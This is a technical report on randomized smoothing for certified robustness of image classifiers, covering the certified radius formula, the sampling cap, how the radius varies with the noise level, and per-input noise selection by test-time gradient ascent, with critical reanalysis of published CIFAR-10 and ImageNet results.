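# Choosing the noise level for each input in randomized smoothing

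## Randomized smoothing and its single noise level

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same when someone alters the input slightly. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The noise is Gaussian, and this report calls its standard deviation, σ, the noise level (papers often use the variance, σ²). The standard method uses one fixed σ for every image. Since 2020, several groups have tried choosing σ separately for each input to get a larger guarantee from the same network.

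Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker computes to make a network misclassify it. They are usually too small for a person to notice. Many early defences worked only until someone designed a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, whatever the attack. Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation when all the pixel changes form one long vector. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change a single pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 of their 255 steps each.

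### The certificate

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents the version of the method that nearly everyone uses. It starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier f, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel. The robustness guarantee applies only to g, so f may still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

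Let p_A be the probability that f predicts the most likely class under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.1. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, but very slowly.

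Most work uses a simpler form. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, putting 1 − p_A in its place gives a radius that is never too large:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This is still the usual expression in recent papers such as *RRISE* (2026). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short form certifies nothing when p_A is 0.5 or less, though the long form may still certify a radius. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, the long form gives a radius of about 0.36σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted this limitation because they found that the probability outside the top class typically goes to one runner-up rather than to many classes.

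In the proof for two classes, an attacker shifts x by δ, and we know only that f predicts class A with probability p_A when the noise is centred on x. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one least likely to predict A when the noise is centred on x + δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. It predicts A there with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This probability exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since f could be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone. The proof assumes that the noise has the same width around x and x + δ, which is true when σ is the same everywhere.

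The theorem holds for any f, whatever its size or architecture, so smoothing could be applied to ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes) when other certified defences could not. The radius is the product of σ and a factor that increases with p_A. Raising σ normally lowers p_A, so a gain in the first factor is normally offset, at least in part, by a loss in the second.

### Certifying one input

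Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first draws noisy copies of the image, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent prediction as its guess at the top class. It then draws a fresh batch, usually of 100,000 copies, and counts how many f assigns to the guessed class. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, which replaces p_A in the formula for the radius. If the bound is above 0.5, the procedure returns the guessed class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains, returning no class.

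The bound comes from a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for estimating a proportion. If k of n copies receive the guessed class, the bound is the value of p at which k or more copies would receive it with probability α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so a reported radius has at most a one in a thousand chance of being too large. For typical images, using the bound instead of the true p_A reduces the radius only slightly. When 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius about 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for a true p_A of 0.99.

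Certifying inputs takes a lot of computation. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* estimates that certifying the full validation set of 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Some of this computation is avoidable. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) gives sequential procedures that use fewer samples to decide only whether an input is robust at one given radius, and a randomized variant of the Clopper-Pearson interval that yields strictly stronger certificates. Still, certification usually takes 100,000 passes through the network per input, and any search for a better σ adds to that.

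### The sampling cap

Sampling also limits the certified radius. The radius is largest when all n copies receive the same class. The Clopper-Pearson bound is then the p for which n agreements have probability α, so pⁿ = α and p = α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is about 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81. No input can then have a certified radius above about 3.81σ, even if f predicts the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

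The cap on the certified radius is 0.46 at σ = 0.12, 0.95 at σ = 0.25, and 3.81 at σ = 1.00. Taking ten times as many samples, or a million per image, raises the cap only from 3.81σ to about 4.35σ. (Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but they rounded that figure, and their formula gives nearly 220,000.) Raising σ increases the cap in direct proportion and requires no extra samples.

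If the base classifier has a flat decision boundary, the exact formula returns the true distance from x to the boundary for every σ. An input at distance 1 should therefore get a radius of 1 at every noise level. With 100,000 samples, however, it cannot get this radius when σ is below about 0.26, and at σ = 0.12 it gets at most 0.46. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe this as under-certification, and it is worst for the inputs farthest from the boundary.

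The cap affects certified accuracy, the field's main measure of success. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is the accuracy of g on unaltered images, with abstentions counted as errors. As r grows, certified accuracy declines gradually until r reaches the cap, then drops abruptly to zero because no input can have a certified radius above the cap. Súkeník and colleagues call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls".

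### What a larger global σ costs

A large σ raises the cap but has drawbacks, as Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, show. They trained a separate 110-layer network for each noise level and certified the full test set.

| Radius | Certified accuracy at σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% | 83% |
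| 0.25 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 41% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 43% | 34% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 14% | 14% |

Certifying any image at radius 1.0 requires raising σ to 0.50, which lowers ordinary accuracy by 17 points compared with σ = 0.12. At σ = 1.00 the classifier labels fewer than half of the images correctly. ImageNet shows the same pattern. The σ = 0.25 model has an accuracy of 67% and certifies 49% of images at radius 0.5, while the σ = 1.00 model has an accuracy of 44% and certifies 12% of images at radius 3.0.

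Part of the loss is unavoidable, because heavy noise destroys the detail that separates the classes. But Súkeník and colleagues broke down the errors in Cohen and colleagues' evaluation and found that more of the loss came from abstentions, where the procedure gives no answer, than from wrong labels. Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29% of inputs and wrong labels from 14.8% to 23.8%, so abstentions account for nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues point out that estimating p_B separately, as the long form of the radius allows, would avoid some of the abstentions.

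Increasing the noise also reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. Súkeník and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues: accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1. The proposed explanation is that smoothing shrinks a class region surrounded by others and expands the regions around it.

The last column of the table is the envelope, the best certified accuracy at each radius over several models or noise levels. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, plot envelopes for their main results, taking the best model at each radius from a large grid of settings. An envelope fairly summarizes what a training method can do if the user knows in advance which radius matters, but it does not describe the performance of any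 one classifier. No single noise level in the table gives both the 83% at radius 0 and the 14% at radius 1.5.

A second summary, the average certified radius (ACR), does not require choosing a radius. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrongly classified inputs counted as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, used it to compare models whose certified accuracy curves cross, and noted that it equals the area under such a curve. ACR has since become a standard metric, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, point out that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. In their extreme case, a classifier always predicts the same class. On a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, it is right on half the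 inputs, each with the largest radius that many samples can certify, so its ACR is about 1.9. A classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9 has an ACR of at most 1.28. The criticism seems to me mathematically correct, and it means that a gain in ACR does not show which inputs benefited unless certified accuracies are reported with it.

### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds regardless of how f was trained, but getting a useful radius depends on the training. A network trained only on clean images cannot be expected to classify heavily noisy ones correctly, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy degrades sharply for such networks. In practice, σ is therefore used in both training and certification, normally with the same value.

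Three training methods recur in papers on per-input noise. Gaussian augmentation, from Cohen and colleagues, adds noise of level σ to the training images and otherwise trains as usual. SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues, searches for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier and trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed images. MACER, from Zhai and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger certified radius on correctly classified inputs, and it trains without adversarial attacks.

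The training method changes which global σ gives the highest ACR. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhai and colleagues, the ACR of Gaussian augmentation rises from 0.416 at σ = 0.25 to 0.491 at σ = 0.50, then falls to 0.458 at σ = 1.00. Over the same noise levels, the ACR of SmoothAdv rises from 0.538 to 0.709 to 0.787, and that of MACER rises almost identically, to 0.792. Some of their advantage over Gaussian augmentation comes from easy inputs. Sun and colleagues found that the methods with higher ACR have a lower p_A on hard inputs than plain Gaussian augmentation does.

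There is no agreed rule for setting the global noise level. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) reports that people choose it arbitrarily or by cross-validation. Better training raises the whole set of curves but doesn't remove the trade-off, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still says that a fixed noise level cannot achieve strong performance at both small and large radii. Since the best σ differs between inputs, a classifier that chose it for each input could in principle match or even exceed the envelope of the curves at every radius, provided that the certificate remains valid.

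## How the certified radius of one input depends on the noise level

Take one image x and one base classifier f, and keep both fixed while σ varies. The top-class probability then becomes a function of σ, and so does the certified radius:

R(σ) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A(σ)).

The sigma-radius curve of an input plots its certified radius against the noise level σ. Choosing σ for that input means looking for the highest point of the curve, so the possible gain in radius depends on the curve's shape.

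### The slope of the curve

Write z(σ) for Φ⁻¹(p_A(σ)), so that R = σz. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, differentiate this product to get the slope:

R′(σ) = z(σ) + σ · z′(σ).

The term z(σ) is the gain from extra noise if p_A stayed the same. It is positive for any input that has a certificate. The other term is usually negative, because more noise usually pushes more of the noisy copies out of the class. At a peak the two cancel, which gives the condition

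z′(σ) = −z(σ)/σ.

At the peak radius, a 1% increase in σ lowers z by 1%. If z falls more slowly than that, more noise would increase the radius, and if it falls faster, less noise would. The value of p_A at a single σ is not enough to tell which change is needed, because two images can both have p_A = 0.95 at σ = 0.5 when one needs more noise and the other needs less.

When p_A is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the radius. If p_A falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, z drops 17%, from 3.72 to 3.09, so σ has to rise by about 20% to keep the radius the same.

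### A flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary of f is flat and lies at distance d from x. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and that part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A copy therefore stays in the class with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ). This gives z = d/σ, so the exact radius σz equals d at every σ. Cohen and colleagues prove this for every two-class linear classifier and also show that smoothing leaves such a classifier's predictions unchanged.

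The sampling cap reduces the certified radius at low noise, as Súkeník and colleagues show in a plot for d = 1. Taking more samples is not a practical fix, because certifying the full distance at σ = 0.12 would require more than 10¹⁷ of them. Once σ is large enough that the cap no longer limits the radius, the choice of σ hardly matters. By my calculation, 100,000 samples certify a radius within about 4% of the true distance for any σ between 0.3 and 3.

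For an input like this, a per-input σ can recover distance that the cap had hidden, and nothing else.

### A region with a boundary on each side

Now suppose f returns the class of x only inside a slab, with a flat wall at distance 1 from x on either side. A noisy copy can fall beyond either wall, so p_A = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. The table compares this slab with the single flat boundary. The sampled columns assume that the number of agreeing copies equals its expected value, rounded to a whole number.

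| σ | Flat boundary, 100,000 samples | Slab, exact p_A | Slab, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

If the probabilities were known exactly, the slab's radius would only fall as σ grows, so the least noise would be best. In practice a user has to estimate them from samples, and the measured radius peaks at about 0.91 near σ = 0.3. The cap limits the radius at smaller σ, and the second wall limits it at larger σ. A million samples would move the peak to about 0.94 near σ = 0.27, so the best σ depends on the number of samples as well as on the image and the network.

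The fall on the right mostly reflects a weaker certificate rather than a weaker classifier. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier still predicts the inner class out to a distance of 0.93, almost twice the certified 0.48. The formula uses only the total probability of leaving the class, so its radius is for the worst case, in which all of that probability is on one side of x. In the slab, half of it is on the other side, where it doesn't help an attacker. Cohen and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the smoothed prediction never changes anywhere and yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily small.

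Above σ = 1.48, fewer than half of the copies stay inside the slab, so the smoothed classifier switches to the outer class and its certified radius grows again. At σ = 3, the outer class has a probability of 0.74 and a certified radius of about 1.9, twice the largest radius for the inner class. If the inner class is correct, a search for the largest radius up to σ = 3 would return the wrong class with a large certified radius. Súkeník and colleagues note that, as σ grows without limit, the smoothed classifier generally predicts whichever class has the largest volume in the input space. A search over σ therefore needs an upper limit, because the correct label isn't available at test time to reveal the error.

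### A thin strip of another class

In the examples so far, the exact radius for the correct class never rises with σ, but it can when the class of x surrounds a small patch of another class. Suppose f assigns the class of x to every point except those in a thin strip on one side of x, between distances 1 and 1.2. The exact radius is then 1.00 at σ = 0.25, 1.09 at σ = 0.5 and 1.71 at σ = 1.0. At low noise, almost no copies get past the strip, so its near edge acts like a flat boundary. At higher noise, many of the copies that cross the near edge land beyond the strip, back in the correct class.

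Choosing σ for each input can therefore enlarge the radius in two ways. A larger σ raises the sampling cap, and a larger or smaller σ may better suit the local shape of the decision region. More samples could in principle replace the first gain but not the second. For example, the input beside the strip has an exact radius of 1.00 at σ = 0.25 regardless of the number of samples.

In high dimensions, the noisy copies that determine p_A lie far outside the certified ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and Gaussian noise added to all of them has a length close to σ√3072. That is about 14 at σ = 0.25 and 55 at σ = 1.0, while certified radii are mostly below 2. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderately high σ, noisy images and clean ones have almost no overlap. Changing σ therefore changes how far from the image the network is evaluated. A network trained at one noise level was trained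 on images at roughly one such distance, so its sigma-radius curves also depend on how well that training carries over to other distances.

### Curves measured on images

*Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong et al., 2021) plots certified radius against σ for three CIFAR-10 test images, chosen to represent three kinds of behaviour, using a SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 1.00. The first image's radius keeps growing as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.00. The second's is largest at about σ = 0.85. The smoothed classifier labels the third correctly only when σ is below roughly 0.6, and Chen and colleagues recommend σ = 0.25 for it. A global σ of 1.00 would suit the first image, leave the second with slightly less than its largest radius and cause the third to be misclassified.

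Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to distance from the decision boundary, since images far from it tolerate heavier noise than images close to it. I think distance is only half of the explanation, because an image close to a flat boundary would keep its correct label and its small radius at every σ. For the third image to lose its label at σ = 0.6, the boundary has to curve around it, or other classes have to lie on several sides of it, at the distances that the noise reaches.

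The same paper varies a global σ at test time, which in effect averages the curves of 500 images. For the network that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius is highest at σ = 0.43. For a MACER network trained at σ = 1.0, it is highest at 0.90, and for the SmoothAdv network at 0.97. Each average peaks slightly below the training noise level, and for the first two networks the gain over testing at the training level is very small. Most of the potential gain from choosing σ for each input is lost in these averages, because images whose curves peak at much lower σ and images whose curves peak at much higher σ partly cancel out.

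In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev report that the σ maximizing the certified radius varies substantially between CIFAR-10 test images. They use one fixed base classifier, a denoised smoothing model in which a pretrained diffusion model removes the noise and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. They describe the distribution of the best σ as usually skewed, with some candidate noise levels best for many more images than others. Part of the variation is between classes, since Kung and Chen find that the average best σ differs across CIFAR-10 classes.

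A misjudged σ reduces the certified radius more when the peak is sharper. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives two hypothetical inputs, each with noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The first has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, so only the middle level gives a certificate. The second has radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1. The paper also uses its measured curves to criticize an earlier scheme that takes the largest σ at which an input can still get a certificate. In the slab example, that rule would choose a σ just under 1.48, where the radius is almost zero.

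### One peak or several

A search that moves σ in whichever direction increases the radius will find the best value only if the curve has no lower peak on which it could stop. Two properties from optimization theory would rule that out. A curve is concave if the straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. It is quasiconcave if, between any two of its points, it never drops below the lower one:

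R(θσ₁ + (1 − θ)σ₂) ≥ min{R(σ₁), R(σ₂)} for every θ between 0 and 1.

A function of one variable is quasiconcave, or single-peaked, if it never rises again once it has started to fall. Kung and Chen mainly use the strict version, which replaces ≥ with > for distinct points and θ strictly between 0 and 1, and so also rules out flat stretches. Every concave function is quasiconcave, but some quasiconcave functions, such as a bell-shaped curve, are not concave because their tails curve upward.

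Kung and Chen give an intuitive reason to expect the radius to have a single peak as σ increases. At low noise, nearly all noisy copies stay in the class, so the radius grows with σ. Once the noise reaches other classes, z falls quickly and the radius shrinks. The slab follows this pattern up to σ = 1.48, but not over a range that extends to σ = 3, because the radius rises again for the outer class.

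Kung and Chen checked real curves from four networks, using images that the standard method can certify. For each image, they located the peak by grid search and then estimated the slope at about 20 values of σ, computing each radius from 100,000 samples. They counted a curve as quasiconcave if every estimated slope was positive left of the peak and negative right of it, and as concave if the second derivative was not positive at any tested value.

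| Dataset | Training σ | Range of σ tested | Passed as quasiconcave | Passed as concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 97% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 98% | 7% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 93% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 90% | 0% |

The samples were small. The 98% comes from 164 images, three of which failed, so a 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 95% to nearly 100%. Kung and Chen suggest that more curves fail on ImageNet because its larger images and greater number of classes make the networks' decision boundaries more complex.

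Kung and Chen describe these shares as upper bounds, because a curve's slope can have the wrong sign between the tested values. When all 20 slopes have the right sign, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the slope has the right sign for at least 86% of the σ values in the range. This figure also assumes that the 20 values were drawn at random, but Kung and Chen fixed them in advance and, for the second CIFAR-10 network, placed most of them close to the training noise level. That network's tested values above 0.35 are 0.05 apart, so the test could miss a small dip between two of them. The test also did not go beyond σ = 0.66, where two of the three curves in *Insta-RS*, for a network trained with more noise, are still rising.

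The low shares for concavity need more caution. Kung and Chen say that any curve their test rejects lacks the property, but this would hold only if they knew each radius exactly. For the slab, the true curve is concave near σ = 0.5. For three neighbouring values of σ spaced 0.01 apart, the second difference (the sum of the outer two radii minus twice the middle one) is about −0.0001, but its sampling error is about 0.008. Its sign is therefore nearly random, and a truly concave curve would almost certainly fail a test that checks 20 such differences. A wider spacing would reduce the problem, but some of the rejections may still be due to sampling error.

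Slopes are much easier to measure than curvature. For the same slab, the radii at σ = 0.45 and σ = 0.55 differ by about 0.06, with a sampling error of only 0.005. The sign of the slope is uncertain mainly near the peak, where the slope is nearly zero and a mistake has little effect on the radius. The evidence that most curves have a single peak within the tested ranges is therefore stronger than the evidence that so few are concave.

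Kung and Chen have no proof that sigma-radius curves must be single-peaked, and they say it is unknown how far the property extends to other datasets. Their bisection search nevertheless relies on this property. If a curve has two peaks, the search can settle on the lower one and give the input a smaller radius than it could have had.

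## Test-time gradient ascent on the noise level

Measuring the full curve of certified radius against σ takes a lot of computation, because each point needs its own certification. Alfarra and colleagues instead estimate the curve's slope from as little as one noisy copy of the image, move σ slightly in the direction that increases the radius, and repeat this several hundred times. They posted the method in 2020 and published it at the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2022. It works on an existing network without retraining. The search adjusts σ for one test image, and the standard procedure then certifies the image at the resulting σ.

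### The objective

The search starts at σ₀, the noise level at which the network was trained. Let c_A be the class that the smoothed classifier predicts at σ₀. Alfarra and colleagues look for the σ that gives this class the largest radius:

σ*(x) = argmax over σ of (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(E f_A(x + ε)) − Φ⁻¹(max over c ≠ c_A of E f_c(x + ε))]

Here E is the average over the noise ε, and f_c is the network's softmax output for class c. The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1 across the classes. The expression is the long form of the certified radius. Fixing c_A prevents the failure in the slab example, where σ grows until the smoothed classifier predicts another class with a larger radius.

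The softmax outputs replace the votes that certification normally counts. A tiny change in σ usually moves none of the sampled copies across a decision boundary, so the vote count stays the same and its derivative is zero, whereas softmax outputs change smoothly. Zhai and colleagues had already shown that the radius formula also holds for a classifier that averages softmax outputs, and had observed that a few samples approximate the average. The soft radius is used only to choose σ, and the final certificate is still computed from 100,000 votes.

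### Reparameterizing the noise

The search needs to know how an average such as E h(x + ε) changes with σ, where h is one of the softmax outputs. The difficulty is that σ determines the distribution of ε. Differentiating the Gaussian density directly gives

d/dσ E[h(x + ε)] = E[h(x + ε) · (‖ε‖²/σ² − d)/σ],

where d is the number of pixel values. This is correct on average, but estimates from single samples scatter enormously. The quantity ‖ε‖²/σ² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is about 78 for a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose h equals 1 for every noisy copy, so that the true slope is zero. At σ = 0.5, an estimate from one copy would still have a standard deviation of about 157.

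The alternative is to draw ε̂ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and set ε = σ·ε̂. The noise has the same distribution as before, so the average is unchanged, but σ now appears inside the function:

d/dσ E[h(x + σε̂)] = E[ε̂ · ∇h(x + σε̂)].

If h is constant, every sample now gives exactly zero. The first estimator relies on how the output correlates with the length of the noise, while this one directly measures how the output changes when the same noise pattern is stretched. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives in a neural network, gives ∇h. Alfarra and colleagues borrowed the technique from the training of variational autoencoders, a type of generative model. Some variance remains, because if a network's output changes steeply between nearby points, the slopes still differ widely from sample to sample.

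### One update

At step k, the algorithm draws n noise patterns, adds them to the image at level σ_k and averages the softmax outputs. It takes the largest average, E_A, and the second largest, E_B, and computes

R̂(σ_k) = (σ_k/2) · [Φ⁻¹(E_A) − Φ⁻¹(E_B)]

σ_{k+1} = σ_k + 0.0001 · dR̂/dσ.

Alfarra and colleagues mostly use n = 1, and n = 8 for MACER networks. After K steps the algorithm returns the last σ.

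For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the network gives one noisy copy a score of 0.90 for the top class and 0.05 for the runner-up. The corresponding values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.64, so the estimated radius is 0.25 × 2.93 = 0.73. Suppose also that scaling up the noise in this copy lowers the first score by 0.6 per unit of σ and raises the second by 0.4. The increase in the factor σ/2 then contributes 1.46 to the slope of the radius and the changing scores contribute −1.82, for a total of −0.36. The gradient step lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.49996.

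The search needs many steps because each one is so small. Alfarra and colleagues tried step counts K from 100 to 900 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 400 on ImageNet. At the largest K, the average time per image rose from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 110 to 136 seconds on ImageNet.

Kung and Chen object that the method assumes concave sigma-radius curves. Standard guarantees on the speed of gradient ascent do need concavity, but gradient ascent can reach the top of any curve with a single peak if the slope estimates are good. Their other objection seems more serious. They found that slopes estimated from few samples vary widely, and that even the sign became stable only above about 500 samples.

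### Whether the radius can shrink

Alfarra and colleagues note that solving their objective can at worst leave the radius unchanged from its value at σ₀. This is true of the exact maximum, since σ₀ is itself a candidate, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee it. The algorithm follows noisy gradients for a fixed number of steps and returns the last σ without checking whether it is better than σ₀.

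The algorithm also picks the top class again at every step, although the objective holds the class fixed. With n = 1, the top class is whatever the network predicts for one noisy copy, and the gap between E_A and E_B measures how confident the network is about that copy rather than how often the copies agree. If a network confidently assigns half of the copies to cats and half to dogs, the certified radius is zero or close to it, but each copy has a wide gap, which favours raising σ further. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) describes a toy case in which the search ends in a misclassification with a very large radius.

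The CIFAR-10 results show that the radius shrinks for some images. If every image kept its class and at least its old radius, certified accuracy could not fall at any radius. For the network trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.12, accuracy at radius 0 fell from 79.9% to 77.2% after 100 steps and to 68.3% after 900. At least 11.6% of the test images were therefore classified correctly at σ₀ but not after 900 steps. For the network trained at σ = 0.50, accuracy at radius 0 fell from 63.7% to 54.8% after 900 steps.

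A final comparison would prevent some of this. Kung and Chen's search ends by comparing the σ it found with σ₀ and keeping whichever gives the larger radius. To achieve Alfarra and colleagues' objective, the comparison would also have to check that both noise levels give the same class.

### Results on unchanged networks

Alfarra and colleagues tested two standard image networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a global σ and the second is for a per-input σ with the same trained network. The published method also keeps a memory of past inputs, but this memory never changed a radius in these experiments.

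| Dataset | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 79.9% → 77.2% | 40.1% → 47.8% | 20.2% → 27.6% | 0% → 1.2% | 0.591 → 0.784 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 76.0% → 75.7% | 46.7% → 52.1% | 26.5% → 30.6% | 0% → 4.2% | 0.681 → 0.799 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 78.8% → 79.5% | 43.6% → 52.3% | 26.6% → 30.8% | 0% → 4.0% | 0.702 → 0.841 |
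| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation | 66.6% → 67.8% | 49.0% → 53.6% | 37.4% → 42.0% | 19.4% → 23.4% | 1.098 → 1.257 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 60.8% → 62.0% | 54.6% → 57.4% | 42.2% → 47.0% | 25.6% → 29.2% | 1.287 → 1.445 |

Certified accuracy rises at every non-zero radius in the table, usually by three to nine points. The ImageNet figures are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so the SmoothAdv gain of 2.8 points at radius 0.5 would be 14 images. The results date from 2022 or earlier, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* has since reported higher certified accuracy than earlier per-input methods at most radii.

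Each certified accuracy is an envelope over three networks trained at different noise levels, and for the per-input σ also over K. The 77.2% at radius 0 comes from the network trained at σ = 0.12 after 100 steps, and the 47.8% at radius 0.5 from the one trained at σ = 0.25 after 600. Following a single network avoids this selection. For the Gaussian-augmentation network trained at σ = 0.25, Alfarra and colleagues give these results on CIFAR-10:

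| Radius | Global σ | Per-input σ, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5% | 73.2% |
| 0.25 | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.75 | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 6.5% |

The gain at radius 1.0 comes from raising the sampling cap, which is a certified radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The cap cannot explain the gain at radius 0.5, because an image that missed this radius at σ = 0.25 had a lower bound on p_A below 0.977, whereas unanimous samples would give 0.99993. For these images, the new σ must suit the local shape of the decision region better.

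The reported ACRs are too high to come from any single network. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and this curve never rises, so the tabulated accuracies set an upper limit on ACR. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian augmentation, the one trained at σ = 0.50 has the highest limits, 0.57 with a global σ and about 0.65 with a per-input σ. The reported values are 0.591 and 0.784, probably because they combine several settings, for example by taking the best radius that any setting gives each image. Based on the same tabulated accuracies, the σ = 0.50 network's ACR rises from an estimated 0.49 to 0.57 after 100 steps, a gain of about 0.08 rather than the reported 0.19.

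### The effect of more steps

Alfarra and colleagues treat K as a measure of how well the search solves its problem, and report that certified accuracy improves consistently as K increases, especially at large radii. Their detailed results suggest that K also limits how far σ can rise.

The reason is that the published code restricts E_A and E_B to between 0.02 and 0.98 before applying Φ⁻¹, which keeps the result finite. When the network gives the top class more than 0.98 and the runner-up less than 0.02, the gap is therefore fixed at 4.11. The slope is then 2.05 for any image, and σ rises by 0.000205 per step. The next table compares the σ that this steady rise would reach with the results for the SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

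| K | σ after a steady rise | Sampling cap at that σ | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.46 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.54 | 40.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 0.182 | 0.69 | 46.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 400 | 0.202 | 0.77 | 46.4% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 600 | 0.243 | 0.93 | 46.6% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| 700 | 0.264 | 1.01 | 46.7% | 24.6% | 7.3% |
| 900 | 0.305 | 1.16 | 46.4% | 23.5% | 11.8% |

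Certified accuracy at each radius jumps almost exactly when the cap passes that radius. An image needs a σ of at least 0.262 to be certified at radius 1.0 after 700 steps, so for at least 7% of the images, σ rose at nearly the full rate throughout. Many searches evidently ran out of steps before reaching a peak.

Súkeník and colleagues criticize the limit of 0.98 because it biases the search against small σ. At low noise an image can have a certified radius of up to 3.81σ, but the search counts at most 2.05σ. The loss in certified radius may be modest. In the slab example, applying the limit to the exact probabilities would move the selected σ from about 0.3 to 0.43 and reduce the certified radius from 0.91 to 0.87.

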